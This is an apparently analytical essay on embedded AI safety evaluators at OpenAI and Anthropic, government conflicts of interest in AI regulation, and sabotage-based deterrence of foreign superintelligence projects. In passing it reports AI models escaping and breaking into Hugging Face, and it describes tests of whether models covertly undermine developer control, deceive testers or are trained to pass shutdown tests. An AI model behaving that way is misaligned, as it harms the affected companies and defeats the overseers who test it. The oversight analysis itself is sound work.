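| Task | Find out whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it | Watch training runs from inside the model and help to fix faults | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is under discussion | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
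| Duration | Four months | — | — | Six weeks from early December; a fuller assessment planned for early 2027 |
| Access | Relevant code, training data, training records and unfinished versions of models, for agreed models and periods | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
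| Payment | — | — | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| Approval of staff | — | — | — | OpenAI approves each person |
| Conversations with employees | Only with staff whom OpenAI has authorised; Apollo may suggest names | — | — | Only with researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
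| Publication | Two reports | Lessons as the work proceeds; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models; the full version goes to a board committee |
| Appeals | — | — | — | OpenAI's contact person, then its executives and the board committee |

Reinforcement learning, in METR's column, is training in which a model tries things and is rewarded for doing well. METR may set its own priorities within the chosen run, so it has more freedom than Apollo, whose task is to test four agreed claims. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR had proposed.

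Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a good term because it lets readers learn what the company decided even when they can't see the documents.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the worst term in the agreement. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, and a company's own staff may use such a model for months before customers do. If Transluce found that an internal model deceived its testers, it could tell the committee but not the public. The restriction would last longest for a model that OpenAI judged too dangerous to release at all. Redaction could address OpenAI's possible objection that a report on an unreleased product would help competitors, without hiding the whole result.

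Under an unusual rule in its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Some such rule is reasonable, since an employee can misremember or exaggerate. But if an engineer told Apollo that managers had stopped a safety test early, the record that would prove it might concern a model or period that Apollo isn't allowed to examine. OpenAI could then keep the claim out of the report by refusing to confirm it, and the public would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

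### Time, and the evaluators' own standard

Transluce will document its conditions according to AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for the minimum conditions in which evaluators should work. A common format would let readers compare one company's restrictions with another's, though documenting a restriction doesn't remove it.

Transluce has six weeks, or about 30 working days less the Christmas holidays, so it should have the 20 working days that evaluators say they often need. Apollo has four months, which is far more. The summer pilot lasted 16 working days, and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack took six.

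Access is of limited use without enough time. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, their report described these agents as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A few outsiders with access to a whole company would face the same problem on a larger scale. Limiting an assessment to one training run can therefore improve it, provided that the evaluators can follow leads beyond that run.

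### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Critics immediately objected that OpenAI had delivered less than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read the company's Slack, where staff message one another. She added that only two of the four seemed really able to talk to employees, who tell evaluators what they are missing.

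If an OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. That helps when assessors know whom to ask for, but it doesn't help an employee who wants to report a problem without her manager finding out. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

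Two of the assessors have more or less agreed with the critics. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo thinks a truly independent assessment would need such access, including to records a developer might prefer to hide. The same article gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI risks. If a model does well on a test of whether it resists being switched off, its developer may have trained it for that test, and only someone who can see the training data can find out.

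OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It calls the four agreements a first phase. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company also argues that different investigations need different arrangements, some on site and some not.

This reply is partly right, because nobody has run a programme like this for long and outsiders are a security risk. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A company that grants access in stages can see whether an evaluator keeps its secrets before sharing more.

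The claim about standards is weaker. The industry had not agreed on a standard, but by November OpenAI had METR's October proposal and the published terms of Anthropic's agreement with METR. It could have adopted either, or explained why not. OpenAI's announcement linked the programme to the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz observes that it did not mention Altman's pledge. He welcomes the agreements, because nobody forced OpenAI to sign them, and considers all four choices good. But he concludes that the agreements don't meet the pledge, and on the published terms he is right. Whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or only postponed it will be clearer in early 2027, when Transluce is due to return with broader access.

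### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. The three said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise about embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that Altman's pledge had been "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

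In a statement quoted by Boise State Public Radio, OpenAI defends the programme and says that it will deepen. The statement doesn't explain the dismissals, so they can't count as evidence that OpenAI punished anyone for helping evaluators. Korbak's account also needs some caution, since a person who has just lost his job may judge his former employer harshly. Transluce's terms confirm his claim that the access falls short, but his claim about what the company secretly wants depends on his word.

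The dismissals could make embedded assessment harder, whatever the reason for them. An outsider in a large company relies on employees who know which records exist and where problems are likely. If other employees suspect that Korbak lost his job for helping assessors, they may tell them less.

### Good authority to look, none to stop

An embedded assessor's authority comes from the developer's consent, which so far covers only inspection. None of the published terms lets an evaluator delay a training run or a release, so an evaluator that found a serious danger could only warn people.

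Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. The comparison is fair as a description of the access. But Anthropic can remove METR, while a bank can't remove its inspectors, and METR doesn't have a bank regulator's power to penalise the company it inspects.

The companies also chose their own examiners. This matters least for METR, which has other funding, including commitments of about $71 million that it raised in the six months to August. Goodfire is a more doubtful case. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. If the sale had gone through, Goodfire would have failed the Forum's condition that AI companies not own their evaluators. Turning down so much money is good evidence that Goodfire values its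 independence. But OpenAI could make another offer, and Goodfire's owners would have reason to stay on good terms with it. Goodfire's findings are also mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consulting than to oversight, so the public should give it less weight as a check on the company.

METR faces a different problem of impartiality because it now examines two rivals on unequal terms. It has six people with broad access at Anthropic, while its first assignment at OpenAI covers one training run. If its report on Anthropic lists more faults, that may be because Anthropic let it see more. Readers who overlook this will punish the more open company, and other developers will learn to be less open. METR says its reports will describe the scope and limits of its access. It could reduce the problem further by running some identical tests at both companies and publishing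 the results side by side.

The mandates clearly define what the evaluators may do, and Transluce's also specifies where to take a complaint. Their weakness is that the company being evaluated picks the targets, so it could pick ones it knows are free of problems. OpenAI offered METR its largest reinforcement learning run, which doesn't seem evasive, and METR may decide what to look for in it. Apollo's four claims are also serious, since they include whether training gave models a reason to undermine their developer's control. But if METR or Apollo finds something alarming in a different run, it needs OpenAI's permission to pursue it.

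Transluce's reporting terms improve on those of the summer pilot. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so managers can't keep them to themselves, and Transluce may say publicly if redactions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The committee can compare the full and redacted versions to see what the company removed, but it is still part of the organisation under review. Transluce's published terms don't require the full report to go to a regulator or anyone else who could act if the committee did not.

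### What a company can take back

The pledges are the easiest thing to withdraw. Amodei promised permanent access, but he describes the commitment as voluntary and unilateral, and no law prevents Anthropic from ending it. OpenAI can let each pilot run out without giving a reason. It can also refuse a request for more data, decline to add an employee to the approved list, or reject a proposed member of Transluce's team. The fuller assessment planned for 2027 is only an intention, and its details are not final.

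If a company broke an agreement before its end, the evaluator might have a claim in court. But courts usually compensate people for money they have lost, so an evaluator that works for nothing, as Transluce does, would probably have little to claim. Refusing payment therefore makes its contract harder to enforce, though it also makes its findings more believable.

A company can't make evaluators forget what they have learned or retract a report that others have read. Expelling a well-known evaluator would also attract attention, particularly if the company had publicly promised to let it in. This gives METR some protection at Anthropic, where it can point to a public promise of permanence. Transluce has less protection, because a six-week pilot that isn't renewed looks like one that simply finished.

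Companies could make it harder for themselves to withdraw an evaluator's access without waiting for a law. An agreement could require 90 days' notice, during which access continues, and let the evaluator publish its unfinished findings along with the company's reasons for ending the work. It could also set a sum that the company would owe to a common fund for evaluators if it ended the work early, which would give even an unpaid evaluator something to enforce. A company that meant to keep its evaluators would lose little by accepting these terms. Amodei wants Congress to go further and require embedded evaluators, which would take the decision away from Anthropic and its competitors.

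## Governments that regulate companies they depend on

If Congress required embedded evaluators, developers could no longer send them away. But the government would then decide who inspects which developer, and it buys the developers' products, taxes their profits and wants them to beat foreign rivals. A home government can regulate a company while also promoting it, investing in it, buying its products and using them for military purposes. Each of these roles can bias its judgement in several directions.

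| Role | Towards leniency | Towards coercion | Towards national firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | It needs the developer's engineers to explain the system | Officials who fear blame for the next accident may restrict too much | It can write rules that home companies already meet |
| Customer | A halt would take away tools its own staff use | It can threaten a penalty to get better contract terms | It wants its suppliers to survive |
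| Promoter | Safety rules may slow growth and exports | It can press a company to release a model early | It wants home companies to win markets abroad |
| Investor | Fines and delays reduce its returns | It can use its stake to influence managers | It gains when restrictions fall on competitors |
| Military user | It doesn't want inspectors near secret uses | It can demand that a company remove limits on use | It wants the best models kept from other countries |

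A government that relies on an industry's taxes has an investor's interest in it even without owning shares, because it loses revenue when the industry slows down. The roles do most harm in combination. A government that is both customer and regulator can use a safety power to bargain for better contract terms, whereas a customer without regulatory powers can only take its business elsewhere, and a regulator that buys nothing has no contract to improve.

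### Separating the promoter from the regulator

The classic remedy is to give the conflicting jobs to different agencies. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote private nuclear power and keep it safe. By the early 1970s, many critics thought the commission was putting promotion ahead of safety. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission had made a mockery of a new environmental law by interpreting its duties under that law too narrowly. At hearings that began the next year, some of the commission's own experts expressed doubt that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work.

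Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety in January 1975, and another agency, later part of the Department of Energy, took over research and development.

The new regulator inherited much of the old one's staff. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential inquiry led by John Kemeny found that the old promotional attitude still influenced regulation. In 2001 the regulator's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio by the end of the year so that it could be inspected for cracks, but then let it run until February. Workers later found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid. Although the regulator no longer had a legal duty to promote nuclear power, its inspector general concluded that it had delayed the shutdown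 largely to spare the owner expense.

A regulator that no longer has to promote an industry can still depend on the companies in it to do some of its work. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation as well as regulate it until 1996, when Congress largely removed that duty after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people because faulty sensor readings had led new flight-control software to push their noses down. The agency had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because it lacked the staff. A House committee found in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that the agency's managers had overruled their own experts at Boeing's urging.

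China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States. China was developing a competing airliner, so it had something to gain from acting quickly, but the grounding was right. Boeing's home regulator was among the last to act. An AI agency with no duty to promote the industry would face the same difficulty if it had to depend on the companies that build frontier models for its knowledge of them.

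### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using a national-security version of Anthropic's model Claude in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the department had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting and awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million in July. That autumn, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, and offered to help the department move to another supplier.

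On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might force it to comply under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

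Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March Emil Michael, the official who had written the case for the designation, told Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

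Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. Under her order, the department was free as a customer to choose another supplier. But when it forbade contractors to have private dealings with Anthropic, it used sovereign power, which no ordinary customer has. Judge Lin also found that the law it had invoked covers sabotage by an "adversary", and that nothing in the record showed what milder measures it had considered. By then the government had backed away from its main technical argument, that Anthropic could access and disable a model already in military use.

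Anthropic lost a second case, over Hegseth's designation of it under another statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority thought training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority also decided the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American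 company that openly builds safety limits into its products.

The government's best argument is that an army can't rely on a supplier who may decide which lawful missions its product can be used for. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a Trump-aligned think tank, criticises Judge Lin for giving this uncertainty too little weight. The uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, but not to stop a parts maker from using Claude for its payroll or to take Claude away from the Treasury.

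A customer without regulatory powers would have let the contract lapse, and an overseer with no contract at stake would have had no reason to demand fewer limits on surveillance. By that standard, the government's interest altered the February measures. The designation that survived is closer to what an ordinary customer might do. It applies to the department's own systems and its contractors' work for it, and doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

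The dispute may also make other developers more cautious about restricting how the government uses their models. In a brief to Judge Lin, 38 people who work at AI companies warned that the measures would discourage open debate about how AI might cause a catastrophe. A safety regulator should want developers to feel free to set such restrictions and to discuss these risks openly.

### The export order of June 2026

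On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two newest models. Fable 5 was its most powerful public model, and Mythos 5 was a related model with hacking abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. According to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026), foreigners inside or outside the United States would need an export licence to use either model. Fortune (2026) reports that this included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

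The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the Commerce Department privately notify a company by letter that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop sales of chips to particular buyers in China, but never to cut off all foreigners from a product that had previously needed no licence.

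The public learned the reason from Anthropic, which said officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said the weakness was minor and existed in other companies' models too, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that Amazon and other companies had warned the department. Amazon has invested heavily in Anthropic but sells its own models, so a suspension could hurt or help it.

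The government relaxed the ban in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 of them according to Engadget. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, after Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks. The public began to regain access to Fable 5 the next day, but only vetted American organisations got Mythos 5 back.

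It is hard to tell whether self-interest affected the choice of target. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic, and reported speculation that the Pentagon dispute contributed. But CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI also delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so Anthropic wasn't the only company that officials slowed down. A difference in danger might explain why OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. If other models had the same weakness, however, a fair overseer would have tested them too and published enough to show that it had.

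The line between Americans and foreigners is a poor match for the stated danger, because a jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one. The explanation may be innocent, since export law applies to foreigners and, without broader safety rules, the department may have had no other tool. The early release to infrastructure companies also made sense, because a model that finds security holes is most useful to people who can fix them. But power grids and hospitals abroad run much of the same software. An overseer with no national interest would have chosen recipients by how much they needed the model and how safely they could keep it, and some would have been foreign.

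Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was speaking as both regulator and promoter when he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to approve Fable 5 and to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". Altman accepted the need for extensive safety tests but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI would profit from choosing its own customers, but his objection is sound, because a government that decides who may use a model can reward its friends without changing any safety standard.

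National interest therefore probably influenced who got the models back first. Judging whether it also influenced the suspension would require evidence that the government hasn't released. The restriction also had no public trigger, end date or test for lifting it. Such limits would have protected Anthropic from a restriction imposed on a pretext.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November over the attack on Hugging Face and other escapes. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he claims that OpenAI broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by misleading people about the safety of its testing, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, a wrong that affects a whole community. Bonta wants a judge to order changes, make OpenAI give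 up profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the two named defendants would together owe $400,000. That is trivial for OpenAI, so the orders and the profits matter far more. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

California has a large financial reason to go easy on AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital for the industry in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit of several billion dollars into a surplus. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI anyway, which makes his accusation more credible.

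Bonta also had a reason to be severe. In 2025 he helped clear OpenAI's restructuring in return for binding security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model, according to a Politico report cited in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). In May a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations argued that the deal had failed to protect OpenAI's charitable mission, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). After the Hugging Face attack, an elected official who had approved the company's safeguards would naturally rather blame the company's culture than his own agreement.

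This could help explain why Bonta sued OpenAI and not Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other companies. California's budget can't explain the choice, because the state profits from both. But the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* shows that another state's chief prosecutor shared Bonta's concern and joined a group pressing OpenAI about the same incident. There is so far no good evidence that a selfish motive altered the suit, and a lawsuit limits the harm such a motive could do. Bonta can only accuse OpenAI, which can answer him in public before a judge decides anything, whereas Anthropic had to obey the export order on the evening it arrived.

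### What can correct an interested government

Courts are better at correcting coercion than leniency. Anthropic could show that it was losing business, and Judge Lin blocked the February measures within a month. When a government is lenient with a developer, the developer has no reason to sue, and the people at risk may never hear of it. Even if they do, US courts will normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

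Courts also defer to governments on security. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the Pentagon's designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that the risk to "a single private company" mattered less than judicial interference with military supplies during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An export order is even harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general law that lets courts review federal agencies, so if the June order was issued under that act, Anthropic would have had to rely mainly on the Constitution to challenge it.

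Legislatures can narrow the powers that governments misuse. The two rulings on Anthropic differed partly because one statute mentions an "adversary" and the other "any person", and Congress could change the second to match the first. It could also require the government to publish its reasons, so that critics could check whether they are true. Judge Lin could compare the Pentagon's official reasons with its emails because the government had to hand over a record of its decision, and nobody has been able to do the same for the export order. Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would remove it and the likelihood that other models share it. The department could do this without describing the jailbreak.

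A separate safety agency would keep the power to halt a model away from officials who sell or buy American technology. The FRONTIER Act would instead give that power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department also promotes American exports. However, legal separation may not be enough. On 28 February, the day after Trump's announcement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to approve Claude for its staff and told them they were strictly forbidden to use it. The decision concerned office software, not reactor safety, but the commission, which Congress had made independent, followed the president as quickly as the ordinary departments did. A safety agency would need leaders the president can't easily dismiss and enough experts of its own to avoid the aviation agency's dependence on Boeing.

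All these remedies do less for people abroad. They can't vote for Congress or for California's attorney general, and the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the US Constitution. A foreign hospital that lost access to Fable 5 in June had no right to a hearing. Too much leniency can also hurt foreigners. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Australians will benefit if a judge in San Francisco orders safer testing, but they will have no say if the state settles for less.

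Governments outside the United States can set conditions for American models sold in their markets, as the EU does, but they can't make an American company supply a model that the US government forbids it to export. Any country that runs public services on an American model has to plan for losing it suddenly and without explanation.

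## Stopping another country's AI project without its consent

A government can halt AI work on its own territory and bar a foreign company from its market, but it has no authority over a project in another country. If persuasion and sanctions fail, it has to choose between accepting the project and using sabotage or force against it. A rival government is the most likely to consider force, and it would benefit from any delay to the project.

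### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that no great power would let another try to dominate the world through AI without responding. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time, which supplied training data to AI developers.

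Their argument concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might quickly invent weapons its rivals couldn't counter, and might even make their nuclear arsenals useless. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as well as its enemies. Its rivals would fear both outcomes and couldn't rely on its promises, so they would disable the project before it succeeded. A state that expected this would have much less reason to try to build superintelligence.

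"Superintelligence Strategy" calls the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI project Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this sabotage would come before the rival had harmed anyone.

In Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the argument begins with a forecast that frightened states will attack. That forecast doesn't show that they would be right to. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) go further in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* and say that sabotage can be a proportionate and justifiable defence against a bid for total power. They also want states to agree on graduated responses, talk regularly about which work they would not tolerate, and let each other verify what they are doing.

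### Its assumptions and its critics

Deterrence by sabotage works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm is much harder to notice. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had cost far less to develop than its American rivals. Arnold imagines a case in which the United States sees China stockpiling chips and sabotages a project that was only a national cloud service. The United States could also miss a real breakthrough and respond too late. Scher and Thiergart add that developers may be able to spread one large training run over many modest data centres, so looking for a single giant data centre might not be enough.

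Uncertainty also gives each side a reason to attack early. If a government thinks its rival is about to strike, waiting for better evidence may look more dangerous than striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their doctrine, and that verification would help. Both points are probably right. But a state can't verify much inside a rival's data centres without the rival's cooperation, so the safest version of their plan needs some trust between the two, even though a lack of trust is supposed to be why deterrence is necessary.

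The doctrine also needs a recognisable threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at fully autonomous AI research, in which a very large number of AI systems design their successors. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence until it can be made safe, objects that such lines are unclear and that nobody can monitor them. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions whether great powers would recognise the critical point soon enough. David Abecassis of MIRI adds that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react.

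Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years, and that states could agree on earlier thresholds. They also argue that a vague threshold can deter. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be.

A vague trigger for intervention may scare a rival into being more cautious, but it also makes it easier to intervene on a pretext. AI already does part of the research at leading companies, so deciding whether the work has become "fully autonomous" would take judgement, and a competitor would be making that decision.

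The last assumption is that attacks would be effective and limited. MIRI doubts that sabotage could reliably prevent a rival from making progress. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged. The threat of sabotage may therefore not deter a state from continuing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined state would have to spend money on protection, which would slow it down.

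*Against racing to AGI* (2025) agrees that deterrence could slow AI but finds it implausible that deterrence would stop progress for good. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protection so heavy that rivals would see it as a drastic escalation. But a laboratory that remains vulnerable to a foreign government's saboteurs may be vulnerable to criminals too.

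Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is among those who question the comparison with nuclear weapons. He objects, among other things, that a victim might not know who had attacked it, and Delaney agrees. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters even if nobody can identify the saboteur. They may be right about deterrence, but anonymity is a serious defect in an overseer. If nobody knows who disabled a project, nobody can ask for the evidence behind the attack or hold the attacker responsible for a mistake.

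### The law on preventive force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against other states. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that if using force in a given case would be illegal, threatening to use it is illegal too. A government that publicly threatens to bomb a data centre in another country therefore needs the same legal justification as one that bombs it.

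The UN Charter allows force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this literally, while others also allow a state to act against an attack that is about to happen. The second group usually cites the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that states should take more distant dangers to the Council.

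Under the Charter, self-defence requires an armed attack, and training an AI model isn't one, even if the model might later help to win a war. Hendrycks and Khoja write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence could be considered an act of war, but that is a different test. Some lawyers would count a threat as imminent once the victim is about to lose its last chance to stop it. That view helps a state that fears a sudden AI-assisted attack, but it still requires an enemy that intends to attack. The argument for self-defence is even weaker when the fear is a loss of control, because the state building the system may intend no harm to anyone.

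The closest precedent is Israel's attack on Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel said Iraq planned to make nuclear bombs, and that bombing the reactor after it had started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Twelve days later, in resolution 487, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council noted that Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted international inspections, and it called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspectors, but it imposed no penalty.

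The resolution doesn't settle whether a state may ever strike first. The United States voted for it, but its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government objected only because Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. But the vote shows that no member of the Council accepted Israel's claim on those facts, even though an Iraqi bomb would have been a more familiar danger than superintelligence.

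Historians disagree about whether the raid worked. Some credit it with keeping Iraq from having a nuclear bomb by the 1991 Gulf War. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in 2011 that it drove Iraq to start a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. A state that lost an AI project to a foreign attack might similarly start again where inspectors couldn't see it.

International law allows some coercion short of force. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state injured by another's breach of an obligation may take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty with it. Countermeasures must be proportionate, aim to bring the other state back into compliance, and involve no force. A cyberattack might count as force if it did as much damage as a bomb. But no treaty currently forbids a state to build superintelligence, so its rivals have no breach to respond to.

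### What prior agreement adds

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from MIRI that would create such obligations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for those above 10²², and put large groups of AI chips under inspection. The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council.

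Under Article XII of the draft, a member with credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of these limits may take "protective actions", which range from cyber operations to military strikes. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, normally after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The member must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to change a government or take territory.

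For states that join, this is a great improvement on deterrence by sabotage. They know in advance what they have agreed not to do, and the enforcers must obey the same limits. A member accused of cheating has five days to explain itself, and inspectors can demand access to a suspected site within 24 hours. These procedures would make an attack based on a misunderstanding less likely.

The controls on the enforcers are weaker. A member may attack without the Council's approval. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but it decides by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. The draft also asks attackers to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". The law of war is stricter, because it forbids any attack expected to cause excessive harm to civilians, however important the mission.

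Even a member's advance consent may not make force lawful. In 1960 Cyprus signed a treaty that let Britain, Greece and Turkey take action to restore its constitutional order. Turkey relied on the treaty when it landed troops in July 1974, after a coup backed by Greece's military rulers. The coup collapsed within days, but in August Turkey advanced again and occupied more than a third of the island, where its troops remain. Turkey had a strong interest in going beyond the treaty's narrow purpose. Lawyers still dispute whether the treaty permitted force and, if it did, whether the UN Charter allowed a treaty to do so.

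The difference is sharpest for states that never joined, because the treaty doesn't bind them.

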